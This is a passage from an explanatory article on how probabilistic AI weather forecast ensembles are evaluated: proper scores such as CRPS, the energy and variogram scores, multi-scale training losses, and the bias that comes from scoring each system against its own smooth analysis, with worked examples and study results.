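Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested extremes more systematically. They scored forecasts of temperature over land in 2022 from GenCast and from FGN, a Google model trained on the CRPS, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with and without EMOS correction. A record is a value above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. Figures are for three days ahead, except in the last column, which gives ranges over lead times of up to five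 days.

| Forecast | Gain in CRPS over raw ensemble | Gain in Brier score for records | Observed records per forecast record | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw physics-based ensemble | – | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| EMOS | 14% | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 25% | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

A simple linear correction brought the physics-based ensemble close to GenCast on overall CRPS, but not on records. The corrected ensemble predicted too many records, probably because its normal distribution gave too much probability to extreme heat. A correction with a more suitable distribution might have done better, so the gap on records can't be attributed solely to the difference between linear and neural methods.

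Other results are less favourable. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found several leading AI ensembles uncalibrated for rain and near-surface temperature, especially for extremes. Wessel and colleagues averaged their calibration checks over all land, which can hide local errors that cancel out. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), a diffusion ensemble for the United States had too little spread. A CRPS-trained version was better calibrated for most variables but still had too little spread for rain and radar echoes, which matter most for thunderstorms.

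### One sharp forecast or an ensemble?

Subich and colleagues argue that an AI model, like a physics-based one, should always produce a plausible state of the atmosphere, partly because other systems need one. For example, some centres steer a physical model towards an AI model's large-scale winds, and an overly smooth forecast is less suitable for this. Subich and colleagues also expect sharper single-forecast models to make better ensemble members.

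Wessel and colleagues argue that single forecasts are a poor basis for judging extremes. They consider it unfair to compare the conditional mean from an MSE-trained model with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. When a heat record was broken, the high-resolution forecast was above the mean of the physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. It therefore had a much lower error on those occasions, which they attribute to its lack of damping rather than to greater skill. They recommend comparing ensembles using proper scores.

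The disagreement is largely about how the forecast will be used. A forecaster who needs a realistic input for another model can use a single sharp map, but someone deciding whether to issue a heat warning needs a probability. Computing time used to be a good reason to settle for one forecast, but Cheon's model produces 51 members for 15 days ahead in about 69 seconds on one GPU. The case for using an ensemble in decisions about risk now seems much stronger.

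### Two ensembles that tie on CRPS

Even an ensemble with excellent CRPS can consist of unrealistic maps. Take the earlier five-member ensemble, in which each member has one complete storm, centred on places 6 to 10 in turn. Now shuffle the five values at each place among the members. One possible result is:

| Place | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | +5 | −30 | +5 | −30 | +5 | −15 | +5 |
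| Member B | +5 | +5 | −15 | +5 | −30 | +5 | −15 |
| Member C | +5 | +5 | −15 | −15 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Member D | −15 | +5 | +5 | −15 | −15 | −30 | +5 |
| Member E | +5 | −15 | −30 | +5 | −15 | +5 | +5 |

No member contains a realistic storm any more. But each column has the same five values as before, so the forecast distribution at each place is unchanged, as are the ensemble mean, its RMSE, the spread and the rank histogram. The next table gives average scores when the real storm is equally likely to be at any of the five positions. Lower is better in every row.

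| Score | Coherent storms | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, averaged over the fifteen places (hPa) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Energy score (hPa) | 5.20 | 6.41 |
| Variogram score for neighbouring places (hPa²) | 528 | 912 |
| CRPS for the average pressure over all places (hPa) | 0 | 0.27 |
| CRPS for the lowest pressure anywhere (hPa) | 0 | 0.60 |

The last two rows are zero for the coherent ensemble because every storm has the same depth and average pressure, so every member predicts both correctly.

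The same problem arises with several variables at one place. In the earlier wind example, a wind of 10 m/s was equally likely to blow from the west or from the south, so an ensemble containing those two winds is correct. Suppose another ensemble contains a calm and a south-westerly wind of 14 m/s. In both ensembles, each wind component is equally likely to be 0 or 10 m/s, so they get the same CRPS if each component is scored separately. *Vernier* (2026), which describes a model of surface weather at scales below a kilometre, reports that forecasts of both wind speed and direction got worse when its developers replaced a joint score for wind with separate CRPS terms for the two components.

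### Scores for whole maps

The energy score extends the CRPS from single values to whole maps:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathrm E\,\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathrm E\,\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two maps drawn from the ensemble, $y$ is the observed map, and the double bars stand for the root-mean-square difference between two maps. The score is strictly proper, so in theory it detects any fault in the joint distribution. In practice, Pic and colleagues report that it is more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the relationships between places, and that it becomes less sensitive as the number of places grows.

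In the storm example, shuffling raises the energy score by 23% on a single row of fifteen places. If a large ensemble covers a hundred such rows, with the storm position in each row independent of the others, the root-mean-square difference between two maps averages over a hundred storms. It is then almost the same for every pair, about 12 hPa. The original and shuffled ensembles both score about 5.99 hPa and differ by less than 0.1%. Better averages at each point could therefore have produced much of the AI ensembles' gain in energy score, which Wessel and colleagues took as a sign of better spatial structure.

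The variogram score looks directly at differences between places:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\bigl(\mathrm E\,|X_i-X_j|^p-|y_i-y_j|^p\bigr)^2.$$

The table above uses $p=1$ and counts only neighbouring places. Places 7 and 8 differ by 14 hPa on average in the coherent ensemble and in reality, but by 22 hPa in the shuffled ensemble, and the score penalises that excess. It does not detect a uniform bias, because adding 20 hPa to every value leaves the differences unchanged. A forecaster should therefore use it alongside a score for the values themselves.

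Pic and colleagues also describe a more flexible approach, which is to apply the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome before scoring them. A proper score remains proper under this approach. An evaluator can therefore choose a quantity that matters to users and score its distribution by CRPS. Total rain over a river basin is relevant to flooding, and the highest wind in a region shows whether the ensemble captures a storm's strength. Scoring the fraction of a region with heavy rain gives credit for near misses, as the fractions skill score does. No score measures what its transformation removes, so Pic and colleagues recommend using several. These can be combined in a weighted sum, which is also proper.

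To combine variables with different units, an evaluator usually divides each by a typical size. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) points out that the energy and variogram scores stay proper only if this scale is fixed. If the scale were calculated from the forecasts themselves, a forecaster could lower the score by making the scale larger.

An ensemble could also have the right distribution every day while its storms moved unrealistically from one day to the next. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025) treats a forecast as a path through time and summarises it by a series of integrals. The simplest give the net change in each variable, and later ones describe the order in which variables change. Comparing these summaries gives a strictly proper score for whole sequences. The paper also reviews eight leading AI weather models from 2022 to 2024 and shows that their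 developers had reported little beyond pointwise error. All eight model papers used RMSE, and only two gave forecast activity.

### Training on more than one scale

Developers can also use such scores in training. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, began by simulating a sine wave with a random starting point as the outcome and comparing ensembles of sine waves with various wavelengths. Every ensemble had the same CRPS, even those with the wrong wavelength, because a sine wave with a random starting point has the same distribution of values at every location, whatever its wavelength.

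Their remedy is to smooth the members and the outcome, score the smoothed maps by CRPS, score the detail that smoothing removed in the same way, and add the two scores. In the simulation, a version with three scales identified the correct wavelength. After further training with two scales, ECMWF's AI model had nearly the same CRPS as a model trained in the usual way, but its members had more realistic small-scale detail, although some mismatch remained at the smallest scales. The usual training had produced too much detail rather than too little, especially in maps of geopotential.

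Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compared twelve loss functions. The ordinary CRPS and an energy score for the whole globe both controlled small scales poorly. Every loss that treated scales separately did better, and the weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of score. In a separate test of forecast skill, an energy score for small neighbourhoods did about as well as the CRPS outside the tropics and slightly better within them. The experiments used small models on a grid of about 1°, so the results may differ at higher resolution. ECMWF now trains its operational AI ensemble with a multi-scale loss.

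*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes FGN, a model that learns from the distributions at single points but still produces coherent maps. FGN uses one set of random numbers for the whole globe instead of a separate set for each place, which encourages values in different places to vary together.

### Scoring against a smooth analysis

All these scores assume that competing forecasts are compared with the same outcome. That isn't true when each forecasting system is scored against its own analysis, as is standard for physics-based models. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, January 2026) showed how misleading this practice can be for AI systems. HealDA is a neural network that produces an analysis directly from observations, and its humidity maps are smoother than ERA5's.

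The same forecasts from three ensembles were scored against ERA5 and then against HealDA's analysis. For humidity about three kilometres up, where HealDA's analysis is smoother, all three ensembles appeared better against it by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. RMSE also falls when the reference analysis is smoother. For 500 hPa geopotential, where HealDA has slightly too much fine detail, the scores hardly changed or became slightly worse.

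The two-scale example reproduces the effect. The smooth analysis leaves out the small scales, which the forecasts can't predict. For the last row, the forecaster issues the calibrated distribution for whichever analysis is used as the truth.

| Forecast and score | Detailed analysis | Smooth analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed forecast, MSE | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Smooth forecast, MSE | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Calibrated distribution, CRPS | 0.394 | 0.303 |

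If each forecast is scored against its own analysis, the detailed forecast has an MSE of 0.72 and the smooth one 0.32, although both predict the large scales equally well. In the extreme case, a system whose forecast and analysis are both climatology has a perfect CRPS of zero. A proper score makes honest forecasting the best strategy only when the outcome is given, so that guarantee doesn't hold when forecasters supply the outcome themselves.

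Gupta and colleagues recommend a common reference that no AI system produced, such as ERA5, an operational analysis or observations. But scoring against a shared analysis can still give some models an advantage. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 record-high values in ECMWF's operational analyses for 2022 and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both. GenCast and FGN, which had used the operational analyses in training, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on records when scored against those analyses. When scored against ERA5, they lost most of that advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. The AI ensembles again did better, by 7% to 19% for records, when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither model had trained directly.
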